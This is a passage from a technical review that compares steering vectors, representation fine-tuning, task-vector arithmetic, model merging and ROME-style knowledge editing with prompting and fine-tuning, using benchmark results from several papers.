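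Prompting scored highest on every model. On the 27B model, it scored 1.258, compared with 1.031 for the RePS vector and 0.940 for the vector trained by imitation. On the Gemma-2 models, imitation did slightly better than RePS, even though only RePS trains for removal. The main results include no score for the unmodified model, so it isn't clear how much of each score reflects successful suppression. Under adversarial input, steering generally maintained suppression better than prompting did.

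### Broad aims and exact wording

Results with better vectors don't show whether AxBench's concepts were unusually hard for steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* addresses this with targets at three levels of detail. The first level specifies a broad aim, such as expressing high enthusiasm, the second a manner, such as celebratory emphasis, and the third an exact form, such as using the word "hooray". Each of three domains (personality, sentiment and language features) has eight targets per level, and each target has 70 pairs of answers for training.

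The test used Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rated concept, instruction and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The averages below cover all three models and domains and come from the paper's detailed results, which differ slightly from the averages in its text.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact form |
|---|---|---|---|
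| No change | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference in means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad aims, steering works about as well as a prompt without examples, and even the difference-in-means vector comes close. On Gemma, the RePS vector also matches the prompt with three examples, but it does clearly worse than that prompt on the other two models. Steering does worse than prompting when the target specifies a manner, and far worse when it specifies an exact form, while prompting scores about 3 throughout.

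The drop makes sense because a word such as "hooray" may appear only once in an answer, so it has little effect on activations averaged over many tokens. Even a perfect vector for the word would push towards it at every token, not just at suitable moments. A prompt can state the requirement directly. For most exact targets, the search over strengths for the difference in means selected 1, the lowest value selected for any target, which suggests that no greater strength worked better.

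This helps explain the AxBench results, because its concept descriptions tend to name particular words. If these concepts are closer to exact forms than to broad aims, the AxBench ranking overstates how far steering lags on traits such as enthusiasm or independence. In Bas and Novak's results, which fit this pattern, steering came close to prompting on personality traits but fell far behind on public figures.

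Besides the level of detail in their targets, the two benchmarks differ in their questions and training pairs. In AxBench, a model must work a concept into answers where it usually has no place, such as gambling terms in an answer about fictional noble families. The newer test uses questions from the same domain as the target, so an enthusiastic or independent answer is a natural reply. Its training pairs also differ by as few words as possible, which should produce a cleaner difference-in-means direction. Either change could raise steering scores even if the targets were equally specific. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test broad and exact targets on both related and unrelated questions.

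## Accuracy tests: representation fine-tuning against conventional fine-tuning

A language model graded the answers in the concept-control tests. Mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions have right answers, so a short program can grade the responses without judging style. On such tests, changes to activations have come much closer to matching fine-tuning than simple steering did on AxBench, usually because researchers trained the changes on the task itself.

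### How LoReFT changes an activation

The best-known form of representation fine-tuning is LoReFT, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced. It changes an activation h as follows:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix with r rows and d columns, where d is the number of entries in h. Its rows have length one and are at right angles to each other, so they define r directions in the space of activations. Rh is the activation's current position along these directions, and LoReFT moves it to Wh + b, where W is a second matrix and b is a list of r constants. Subtracting Rh from Wh + b gives the move needed along each direction, and Rᵀ converts those r numbers into a change to the whole activation. The part of h at right angles to these directions doesn't change. Training adjusts R, W and b to make the correct output more probable.

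In a rank-1 example with two activations, R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0.5) and b = 1. For h = (1, 2), the current position is Rh = 1 and the new one is Wh + b = 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so LoReFT adds 1 to the first activation and gives (2, 2). For h = (5, 2), the new position is again 2, so LoReFT subtracts 3 from the first activation and also gives (2, 2). For h = (1, −2), it gives (0, −2). A fixed steering vector of (1, 0) would turn these three vectors into (2, 2), (6, 2) and (2, −2).

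If W equals R, then Wh and Rh cancel and the formula becomes h + Rᵀb, which is steering with a fixed vector. In general W differs from R, so the change depends on the input, as it does with LoRA. This puts LoReFT between steering and fine-tuning. LoReFT is based on experiments that copy part of an activation from a run on a different input, much as Mini and colleagues copied the cheese channels between mazes, but it learns the replacement values instead of copying them from another run.

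LoReFT trains 2rd + r numbers for each intervention that has its own parameters, where r is the rank and d is the width of the layer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes the method as often effective enough from rank 4 upward. At rank 4, a layer of width 4,000 needs 32,004 numbers, about eight times as many as a steering vector and almost exactly as many as a rank-4 LoRA on one square matrix. LoReFT trains fewer numbers than LoRA mainly because it is applied in fewer places, while LoRA often changes several matrices in every layer.

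The user chooses which layers LoReFT edits and how many tokens it edits at the start and end of the prompt. LoReFT never edits the tokens the model generates, and affects them only through the edited prompt tokens. The extra computation doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

### Where LoReFT won and where it lost

The table gives average scores from the original tests, and the brackets show the share of the model's weights that each method trained. "Best other" is the highest-scoring alternative that also trains few parameters, such as DoRA (a close relative of LoRA) or adapters (small trainable modules inserted into the network).

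| Test and model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Best other | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | – | 74.7 (0.826%) | 78.1 | 80.2 (0.031%) |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | – | 80.5 (0.670%) | 81.5 | 83.3 (0.025%) |
| Commonsense, Llama 2 7B | – | 77.6 (0.826%) | 80.5 | 81.8 (0.031%) |
| Commonsense, Llama 3 8B | – | 80.8 (0.700%) | 85.2 | 86.6 (0.026%) |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | – | 46.9 (0.826%) | 46.4 | 42.6 (0.031%) |
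| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | – | 51.1 (0.670%) | 50.2 | 49.6 (0.025%) |
| Instructions, Llama 2 7B | 80.9 | 81.5 (0.125%) | 81.7 | 85.6 (0.004%) |
| Language understanding, RoBERTa-base | 85.6 | 84.7 (0.239%) | 85.0 | 84.2 (0.015%) |
| Language understanding, RoBERTa-large | 88.6 | 88.1 (0.225%) | 88.0 | 88.2 (0.014%) |

On the eight commonsense datasets, LoReFT beat LoRA by 3 to 6 points while training about 27 times fewer parameters. Its lead over the best alternative was only 1 to 2 points. Most of the competing scores came from earlier papers, which may not have tuned LoRA well. DoRA beat LoRA by 4.4 points on Llama 3 8B, a wider gap than Lee and colleagues found between well-tuned LoRA variants.

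The other tests were graded automatically, but for instruction following, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won. LoReFT scored higher than even full fine-tuning, and it still scored 81.9 when trained on only a thousand examples. On language understanding, full fine-tuning had the highest average on both models, and LoReFT was within about half a point of LoRA.

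LoReFT scored lower than LoRA on arithmetic, where the model has to write out its reasoning before answering, and the averages understate the gap. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, LoReFT scored 26.0 on the 7B model and 38.1 on the 13B model, compared with 37.5 and 47.5 for LoRA. LoReFT did better on AQuA, with 21.4 and 23.6 against LoRA's 18.9 and 18.5, but AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20. Without AQuA, LoReFT's average deficit grows from 4.3 to 6.5 points on the smaller model and from 1.5 to 3.7 on the larger. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers chose LoReFT's settings on held-out GSM8K training problems.

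*ReFT* suggests that edits to the prompt lose influence as the answer gets longer, and that arithmetic is also harder. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) partly tests the first explanation by comparing methods that act only on the prompt with the same methods acting on every token. After supervised training of Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions, the prompt-only version scored lower in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 3.4 points. The paper describes the difference as not significant, although its table marks five of the eight differences as significant.

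With reinforcement learning, the prompt-only versions scored lower than the others on GSM8K but matched them on MATH, a harder set of problems. Solutions to MATH problems are usually longer, so length can't fully explain the gap on GSM8K. In a test of very long texts, prompt-only LoRA kept its effect but prompt-only representation fine-tuning did not.

The same experiments include a more recent comparison with LoRA, but it is not independent because the two papers share authors. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues used DiReFT, a simpler relative of LoReFT that drops the −Rh term and the right-angle condition. DiReFT had scored slightly below LoReFT in 2024, but they now found it the most effective form. With both methods acting on every token and ranks from 1 to 64, the best DiReFT score on the 8B model was 52.7 and the best LoRA score was 51.3. On a 1B model, LoRA led by 19.6 to 18.6. The two methods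 were thus roughly tied, in contrast to the large advantage over LoRA on commonsense tasks, though these experiments used different tasks. Both methods remained far below Meta's own instruction-tuned versions, which scored 71.3 and 39.6.

A method that matches LoRA can still fall short of full fine-tuning. *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning consistently beat LoRA on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. In its instruction-tuning tests on three smaller models, full fine-tuning's average advantage was between 0.22 and 0.57.

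### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Experiments with an even simpler intervention than LoReFT, applied at every token, suggest that changes to activations can suit long reasoning, despite LoReFT's weakness on arithmetic. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one steering vector at the end of every layer and trained all the vectors by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a solution earns a reward if it gives the correct answer inside a box. For a model with 8 billion weights, the vectors contain about 130,000 numbers, equal to 0.0016 per cent of the number of weights.

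The table compares the vectors with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning by the percentage of correct answers after training on GSM8K. All three methods used the same kind of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Test | No change | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
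| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 48.7 | 49.3 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 61.8 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 46.7 |

On GSM8K, the vectors recovered between 88 and 100 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning. The claim in a later version's abstract that they match full fine-tuning slightly overstates the results in the first version. Across that first version's 16 comparisons, which also include models trained on MATH, the vectors beat full fine-tuning in five, tied in one and lost in ten. LoRA beat the vectors in 13.

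The recovered share is also inflated because two of the models started near zero. Only boxed answers count, so a model that can solve a problem but ignores the format gets no credit. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) reports a GSM8K score of about 65 per cent for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B before any further training. The comparison is loose because instruction tuning is itself extra training, but much of the rise from 0.6 per cent probably comes from learning the answer format.

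Full fine-tuning seems to have gone wrong on some models, as it did in Poupart and colleagues' football test. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 8.5 points below LoRA on MATH. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters helps prevent overfitting, but they acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) has a better design. It tries seven learning rates for each size of update, from very small ones to full fine-tuning, and averages each over three random seeds.

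Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used larger and harder tests in a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained two models by reinforcement learning and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3 unchanged, 42.9 with the vectors and 43.8 with full fine-tuning. The corresponding scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were 11.7, 25.8 and 26.4. On each model, the vectors achieved about 96 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning.

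But those starting scores come from picking each token at random according to its probability. When the researchers always picked the most probable token instead, the unchanged models scored 24.8 and 21.5. That change alone gave over a third of the gain from full training on Qwen and about two thirds on Llama. The training presumably worked in part by making the models' choices less random.

A single vector in Qwen's last layer produced half of the gain from full training. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only shift the probabilities of the next token, and it mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues instead added "To" to the end of each prompt and left the model unchanged, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. On Llama, the last-layer vector made "Step" a more likely first word, and both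 the vector and the added word helped less. Vectors at earlier layers did better, reaching 40.1 on Qwen at the best layer, so a good opening word explains only part of the gain.

Both studies are relevant to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or strengthens those it already has. Supporters of the second view argue that a fixed vector can only amplify what is already in the network, so if vectors recover nearly all of the gain, the abilities must have been there before. Sinii and colleagues present the claim about amplification as a working assumption. It is plausible for such a small change, but not certain, because vectors at every layer also alter the computations that follow. Even if it is true, full fine-tuning might have reached a similar score by learning something different.

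Moving vectors between related models gives some further support to the idea of shared abilities. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94 per cent of the improvement that its own vectors did. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse, so the result depends heavily on the pair of models.

### Function vectors against the prompts they come from

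A vector can also replace a prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with worked examples of a simple task, such as words paired with their opposites. To find the attention heads that carry information about the task, they recorded each head's average activation on these prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, restored the recorded averages one head at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the most influential heads, 10 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B.

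Adding the vector at the last token of a prompt that contained only the new question raised accuracy across six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent on GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent on Llama 2 70B. These figures count only questions that the model got right with ten worked examples, so the full prompt would score about 100. The vector therefore keeps much of the examples' effect without taking up space in the prompt, but loses a good deal of it, especially on the smaller model.

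The vector did better when the prompt contained examples with shuffled answers, reaching 90.8 and 96.5 per cent. Shuffled examples still show the kind of answer expected and its format, so the vector may carry the rule better than the format. The tasks are also very simple, with answers such as a French word or a capital city. On 34 further tasks with no examples in the prompt, accuracy was lower, at 46.1 per cent for GPT-J and 74.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B.

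### Equal accuracy and different models

Matched accuracy is good evidence that an intervention that needs fewer resources can replace one that needs more for the tested task. Someone who only needs answers to problems like those in GSM8K has little reason to care how the model gets them. But two models with equal scores don't necessarily give the same answers. On a test of 500 questions, two models that each get 64 wrong both score 87.2 per cent. They could miss the same 64 questions or entirely different ones. If they missed entirely different ones, exactly one model would be right on 128 questions, about a quarter of the test.

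In the follow-up study, steering and full fine-tuning had nearly equal averages on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their scores differed on individual benchmarks. On one small set of competition problems, steering scored 18.9 and full fine-tuning scored 30.0. On another, they scored 17.8 and 13.3, respectively. With so few problems in each set, chance could explain much of these differences.

The differences are clearer on tests that differ from the training data. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6 points lower with the vectors than with full fine-tuning on GSM8K, but 6 points higher on MATH. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same reversal, scoring 5 points lower with the vectors on GSM8K and 8 points higher on MATH. A researcher who tested only on GSM8K would have chosen full fine-tuning for both models, even though it did worse on the harder problems in MATH.

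As with the maze agent, a proper test would compare the steered model with several retrained models. In this case, it would compare their answers to each question, on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

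## Arithmetic on weights: task vectors against further training

Fine-tuning usually ends with a model that people use as it is. In task arithmetic, researchers take the change that fine-tuning made to the weights and scale it, reverse it or combine it with other changes. They call this change a task vector:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Suppose a model has only three weights, (1.0, 0.5, −0.2). Fine-tuning one copy on translation gives (1.4, 0.5, −0.3), and fine-tuning another on arithmetic gives (0.9, 0.8, −0.2). Subtracting the original weights from each gives the task vectors, (0.4, 0, −0.1) for translation and (−0.1, 0.3, 0) for arithmetic. Adding both to the original gives (1.3, 0.8, −0.3), which should be able to do both tasks. Subtracting the translation vector from the original gives (0.6, 0.5, −0.1), which should translate worse and otherwise behave as before. The vectors are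 usually multiplied by a factor λ first, which is much like a steering strength.

Translation training raised the first weight by 0.4 and arithmetic training lowered it by 0.1, so the combined model has a value that neither training run produced. Researchers call this conflict interference, and it is the main reason adding vectors can fail.

Vectors can also be combined by analogy. Given models fine-tuned on formal English, casual English and formal French, one could estimate a vector for casual French without any casual French text. The estimate is the formal French vector plus the casual English vector minus the formal English vector.

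Task arithmetic still requires training, because every task vector comes from a fine-tuned model. The experiments therefore compare two uses of training. The arithmetic saves work mainly when the fine-tuned models already exist, or when their owners can't pool the data. Otherwise, training several specialists takes about as much compute as training one model on all the data (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *MergeBench*).

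### Subtracting a behaviour

Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in 2022, according to McClendon's *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One early use was to fine-tune a model on something unwanted, such as toxic text, and subtract the resulting vector from the original model.

There are two obvious alternatives to subtracting a task vector. One is to fine-tune on clean text, which requires examples of the wanted behaviour. The other is gradient ascent, which trains on the unwanted examples but adjusts the weights to make them less probable. If the model gives a token probability p, ordinary fine-tuning pushes the token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push weakens as the model learns. Gradient ascent pushes the logit down in the same proportion, so the push strengthens as the token becomes less probable. Gradient ascent therefore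 has no natural stopping point, and the weights may keep changing long after the behaviour has gone. Subtracting a task vector, which comes from ordinary training, moves the weights a fixed distance.

But reversing a weight change doesn't always reverse its effect. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by w₁w₂, with both weights at 1. If fine-tuning raises both weights to 2, the output becomes four times the input, and the change in weights, τ, is (1, 1). Subtracting τ from the original weights sets both to 0, so the output is always 0. Subtracting it twice sets both to −1, and the network behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

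A test of subtraction therefore needs two scores, one for the target behaviour and one for a control task, where the score should stay the same. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) compares how far each method can lower accuracy on the target task while the model keeps at least 95 per cent of its original performance on the control task. If control accuracy starts at 60 per cent, it may fall no lower than 57 per cent.

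### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

Fine-tuning on sycophantic replies teaches a model more than sycophancy. It also teaches the length, format and subject matter of those replies, and subtracting the task vector removes some of that too. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use a second fine-tuned model to isolate the behaviour. They train one copy to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then take the difference:

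τ₊ − τ₋ = (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

The original weights θ₀ cancel, and so does anything that both training runs changed in the same way. If the task vectors are (0.4, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.3), the second weight might reflect the format that both sets of replies share. The difference is (0.8, 0), which leaves only the change to the first weight. Adding a multiple of this difference to the original model should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. Panickssery and colleagues used the same idea to find steering vectors from paired answers, but applying it to weights requires two training runs.

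The method can be compared with ordinary fine-tuning because the model θ₊ was trained on the same sycophantic replies. If the contrastive vector changes the trait more cleanly on unfamiliar questions, the second fine-tune and the subtraction must be responsible. That would be good evidence that a direction in weight space encodes the behaviour, but it would not explain why the behaviour generalises to unfamiliar questions.

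A comparison with activation steering is harder to interpret, because the methods differ in more than where they act. The effect of a weight change varies with the input, unlike that of a fixed steering vector. The weight vector also comes from gradient training, usually at many layers, while a difference in means is computed by averaging activations at one layer. In AxBench, replacing the difference in means with a trained vector more than doubled the score. A fair comparison would therefore test contrastive weight steering against a trained activation method, such as LoReFT, that uses both sets of replies.

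The boundary between the two families is also not sharp. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an approximate equivalence between small weight updates and changes to activations, and cautions that it may fail for large changes. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, instead turn steering into a weight change. The amount their steering rule adds depends on the activation, but the rule is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so they can fold it exactly into the neighbouring weights.

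### Adding skills: how much of each specialist survives

Adding task vectors to give one model several skills is a form of model merging. The natural alternative is joint training, in which one model learns from all the data at once. Early tests of merging mostly used small models. According to He and colleagues, Ilharco and colleagues tested it on eight image-classification tasks and, using the early language model T5-base, on a set of short language tasks.

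He and colleagues built a larger test from Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They trained five specialists from each of eight starting models, one each in instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, and then merged the five. They divided the merged model's score in each domain by the specialist's and averaged the five ratios. The table gives these averages as percentages for four of the merging methods.

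| Starting model | Simple average | Task arithmetic | TIES | Localize-and-Stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 100.1 |
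| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 95.1 |

Task arithmetic here means adding all five vectors with one shared λ, tuned on separate validation tasks. TIES tries to reduce interference by dropping the smallest entries of each vector, picking for each weight the sign with the larger total, and averaging only the entries with that sign. In the three-weight example, it would keep translation's +0.4 for the first weight and discard arithmetic's −0.1. Localize-and-Stitch trains a mask that selects the weights that matter most for each task. It has the best overall average of the nine methods tested, although four of the people who worked on the benchmark also developed it.

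Merging kept more of the specialists' performance when the models were larger or instruction-tuned. He and colleagues suggest that small models have less room to keep the tasks apart, and that instruction tuning leaves the specialists closer together. They write that merging consistently recovered over 90 per cent of that performance on the larger models without instruction tuning, but their detailed results don't support this for Llama 3.1 8B, where only two of the nine methods passed 90 per cent.

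The high percentages for instruction-tuned models can also be misleading. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned specialist scores 60, and the merged model scores 55. The merged model has kept 92 per cent of the specialist's score but only half of the gain from fine-tuning. Instruction-tuned models already do well in most of these domains, so a merged model could score high on this measure without keeping much of that gain.

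Joint training generally did better than merging on the five domains, particularly when the tasks did not conflict and the data could be balanced. It also made the models forget more of their earlier knowledge, as measured on tests such as reading comprehension and translation. He and colleagues attribute this to how far the weights move, since merging keeps them closer to their starting values. Raising λ improved performance on the five domains but increased forgetting. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly links forgetting to merging methods that move the weights far from the base model, whereas task arithmetic kept them close to it.

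### Merging against joint training on two coding tasks

Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Code LLMs*, compared the two approaches on writing code and summarising it in plain language. They fine-tuned a specialist model for each task, merged the two specialists in four ways, and trained another copy on a mix of the two datasets. The table shows the average percentage change in score across eight measures, relative to the specialists.

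| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | −1.26 | −2.57 | −0.17 |
| Linear average | −7.19 | −4.51 | −2.35 |
| TIES | −10.40 | −3.01 | −2.27 |
| DARE | −7.11 | −4.41 | −0.01 |
| DELLA | −27.64 | −2.08 | −3.63 |

DARE and DELLA both drop some entries of the task vectors and enlarge the rest. DARE drops entries at random, while DELLA takes their size into account.

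Joint training clearly did better than merging on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that merging is the better choice at 7 billion parameters, which is a generous reading of the results. The best merge beat joint training by half a percentage point on Qwen and by less than a fifth of a point on DeepSeek, while the other three merges did worse than joint training on both models. The best merging method also varied by model, with DELLA performing best on the larger Qwen model but by far the worst on the smaller one. A merging method picked at random would have lost 3.5 per cent on average on Qwen 7B and 2.1 per cent on DeepSeek 7B, compared with 2.57 and 0.17 per cent for joint training. Comparing only the best results also favours merging, because the researchers tried four merging methods but only one version of joint training.

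The abstract also gives the merged Qwen 7B model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as 92.7 per cent, which would beat the specialist's 90.9. In the detailed results, the best Qwen 7B merge scores 90.2, one problem behind the specialist and level with joint training.

The merged and jointly trained models had quite different weights, even where their scores were close. In most layers, joint training moved the weights further from the original model than merging did. Part of this difference probably comes from the amount of training, since the joint model was trained on both datasets and each specialist on only one.

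### Merging against joint reinforcement learning

Both of those studies relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. McClendon made the comparison for an agent trained by reinforcement learning on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps with hidden checks on the outcome. He trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on easy tasks (difficulty 1), another on medium tasks (difficulty 2) and a third on both, all with rank-16 LoRA and the same training recipe. He then merged the two specialists with TIES and with RAM+, which averages the weight changes found in both specialists and amplifies those found in only one.

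The table gives results on 168 new tasks. A task counts as completed only if it passes every check, while partial credit is the average share of checks passed.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.6 | – |
| Joint training | 16.1 | 0.539 |
| RAM+ merge | 15.5 | 0.459 |
| TIES merge | 14.3 | 0.446 |
| Difficulty-2 specialist | 13.7 | 0.523 |
| Difficulty-1 specialist | 12.5 | 0.379 |

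Joint training completed 27 tasks and the RAM+ merge 26, which McClendon describes as a statistical tie, though he acknowledges that the comparison is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the number of tasks on which the two models disagreed, runs from about 5.5 points in favour of the merge to 6.7 points in favour of joint training. Joint training gained only 9.5 points over the untrained model, so the result is consistent with merging losing most of that gain.

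On partial credit, joint training beat both merges by a statistically significant margin. McClendon warns against treating this as a real loss of ability, because each model comes from a single training run and the gap could reflect luck. He also notes that the merges did better than the difficulty-2 specialist on completed tasks but worse on partial credit, and argues that a result that reverses between measures can't support a claim about ability. This second argument is weak, because the merges led by only one and three completed tasks, well within noise. Partial credit also deserves more weight than he gives it. The training reward was the share of checks passed, so partial credit measures what joint training improved and what merging was supposed to preserve.

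Joint training and the RAM+ merge scored about the same but often completed different tasks. Both completed 13 of the same tasks, about half of each one's total. Joint training completed another 14 that the merge failed, and the merge completed another 13 that joint training failed. The two merges shared only 14 tasks even though they were built from the same specialists, so the low overlap with joint training doesn't prove that merging made a different kind of change. Small differences in the weights may determine whether an agent finishes a hard task.

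### When separate changes add up

To explain why the two merging methods performed alike, McClendon measured the angle between the specialists' task vectors:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

The cosine between the specialists' vectors was between 0.06 and 0.10, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Random LoRA changes of the same shape gave less than 0.0001, and two checkpoints from one training run gave about 0.8, so the specialists had learned only a little in common. Where two specialists had both changed a weight noticeably, they agreed on the sign 51.9 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. TIES depends on agreement in sign, and RAM+ depends on weights that only one specialist changed. There was little of either, so both methods came close to plain averaging.

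Averaging two vectors halves each change even when they don't conflict. For example, the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1). The halving may be why the merges' partial credit on each task tended to be closer to the specialists' average than to the better specialist's score. Adding the vectors at full strength would avoid it but move the weights further from the original model.

In related work, Zhu and colleagues report that the weight changes for writing code and summarising it were more strongly correlated in the small models, where merging did badly, than in the 7-billion-parameter ones. They read a high correlation as a sign of interference. The evidence is thin, as it comes from four models and two tasks, and a strong correlation could equally mean that the tasks require the same change. McClendon also cites earlier studies that disagree about the cosine. In one, making the task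 vectors more alike ruined the merged model, while another found only a weak relation between the cosine and the quality of the merge.

The angle between two vectors is only indirect evidence of how they affect the model's output. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) proposes a condition on the output itself, called weight disentanglement. Roughly, adding the vector for one task should change the model's output on that task's inputs but not on other tasks' inputs. The study tested this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text.

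Disentanglement may occur because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly. In the network that multiplies its input by w₁w₂, raising either weight from 1 to 2 adds one times the input to the output. Raising both gives four times the input, whereas adding the separate effects would give three. A linear approximation around the original weights also gives three. When the researchers fine-tuned linearised versions of CLIP, task arithmetic worked better. But the linear approximation could not fully explain why it also worked in the nonlinear models.

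Disentanglement is therefore a condition for the arithmetic to work, but it doesn't explain why trained networks come close to meeting that condition. Whether two vectors are disentangled also depends on which inputs are tested. Vectors that don't affect each other's tasks may still interfere on a request that needs both skills, such as a mathematics problem written in French.

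## Editing single facts: targeted edits against fine-tuning and prompting

A knowledge edit is meant to replace one fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and leave everything else unchanged. For several years, researchers reported that specialised editing methods could do this and that fine-tuning could not. Since 2025, better implementations of fine-tuning have outperformed the specialised methods in several tests, and more realistic scoring has lowered the results of nearly every method.

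### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "stands in" and "Seattle". An edit replaces the object. Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. Four measures show how well this worked:

- Edit success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the question that the editor used. Many papers call it reliability or efficacy.
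- Paraphrase generalisation is the share of new answers that survive rewording, as in "In which city would a visitor find the Space Needle?"
- Portability concerns facts that follow from the new one. If the Space Needle is in Paris, the model should also place it in France.
- Locality, or specificity, concerns facts that should stay the same. Pike Place Market should still be in Seattle.

### Storing a new fact in one matrix

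In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known locate-then-edit method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the normal run.

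Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer-15 activation at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLPs, the parts of the network that process each token separately with two weight matrices. Meng and colleagues treat the second of these matrices, W, as a memory. Its input is a key k that represents the subject, and its output Wk is a value that encodes the model's information about the subject.

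The first step in editing a fact is to compute a key k\* for its subject. For the Space Needle, this means running the model on texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random opening, and averaging the input to W at the last token of the name.

Next they keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find a value v\*, an output vector that represents the new fact and makes the model produce "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, to preserve the model's information about what kind of thing the subject is.

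Finally, they solve for a new matrix Ŵ that turns k\* into v\* and disturbs the old memories as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

K and V contain the old keys and values. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C = KKᵀ measures how large the old keys' components are along each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank 1, the same as the smallest possible LoRA update.

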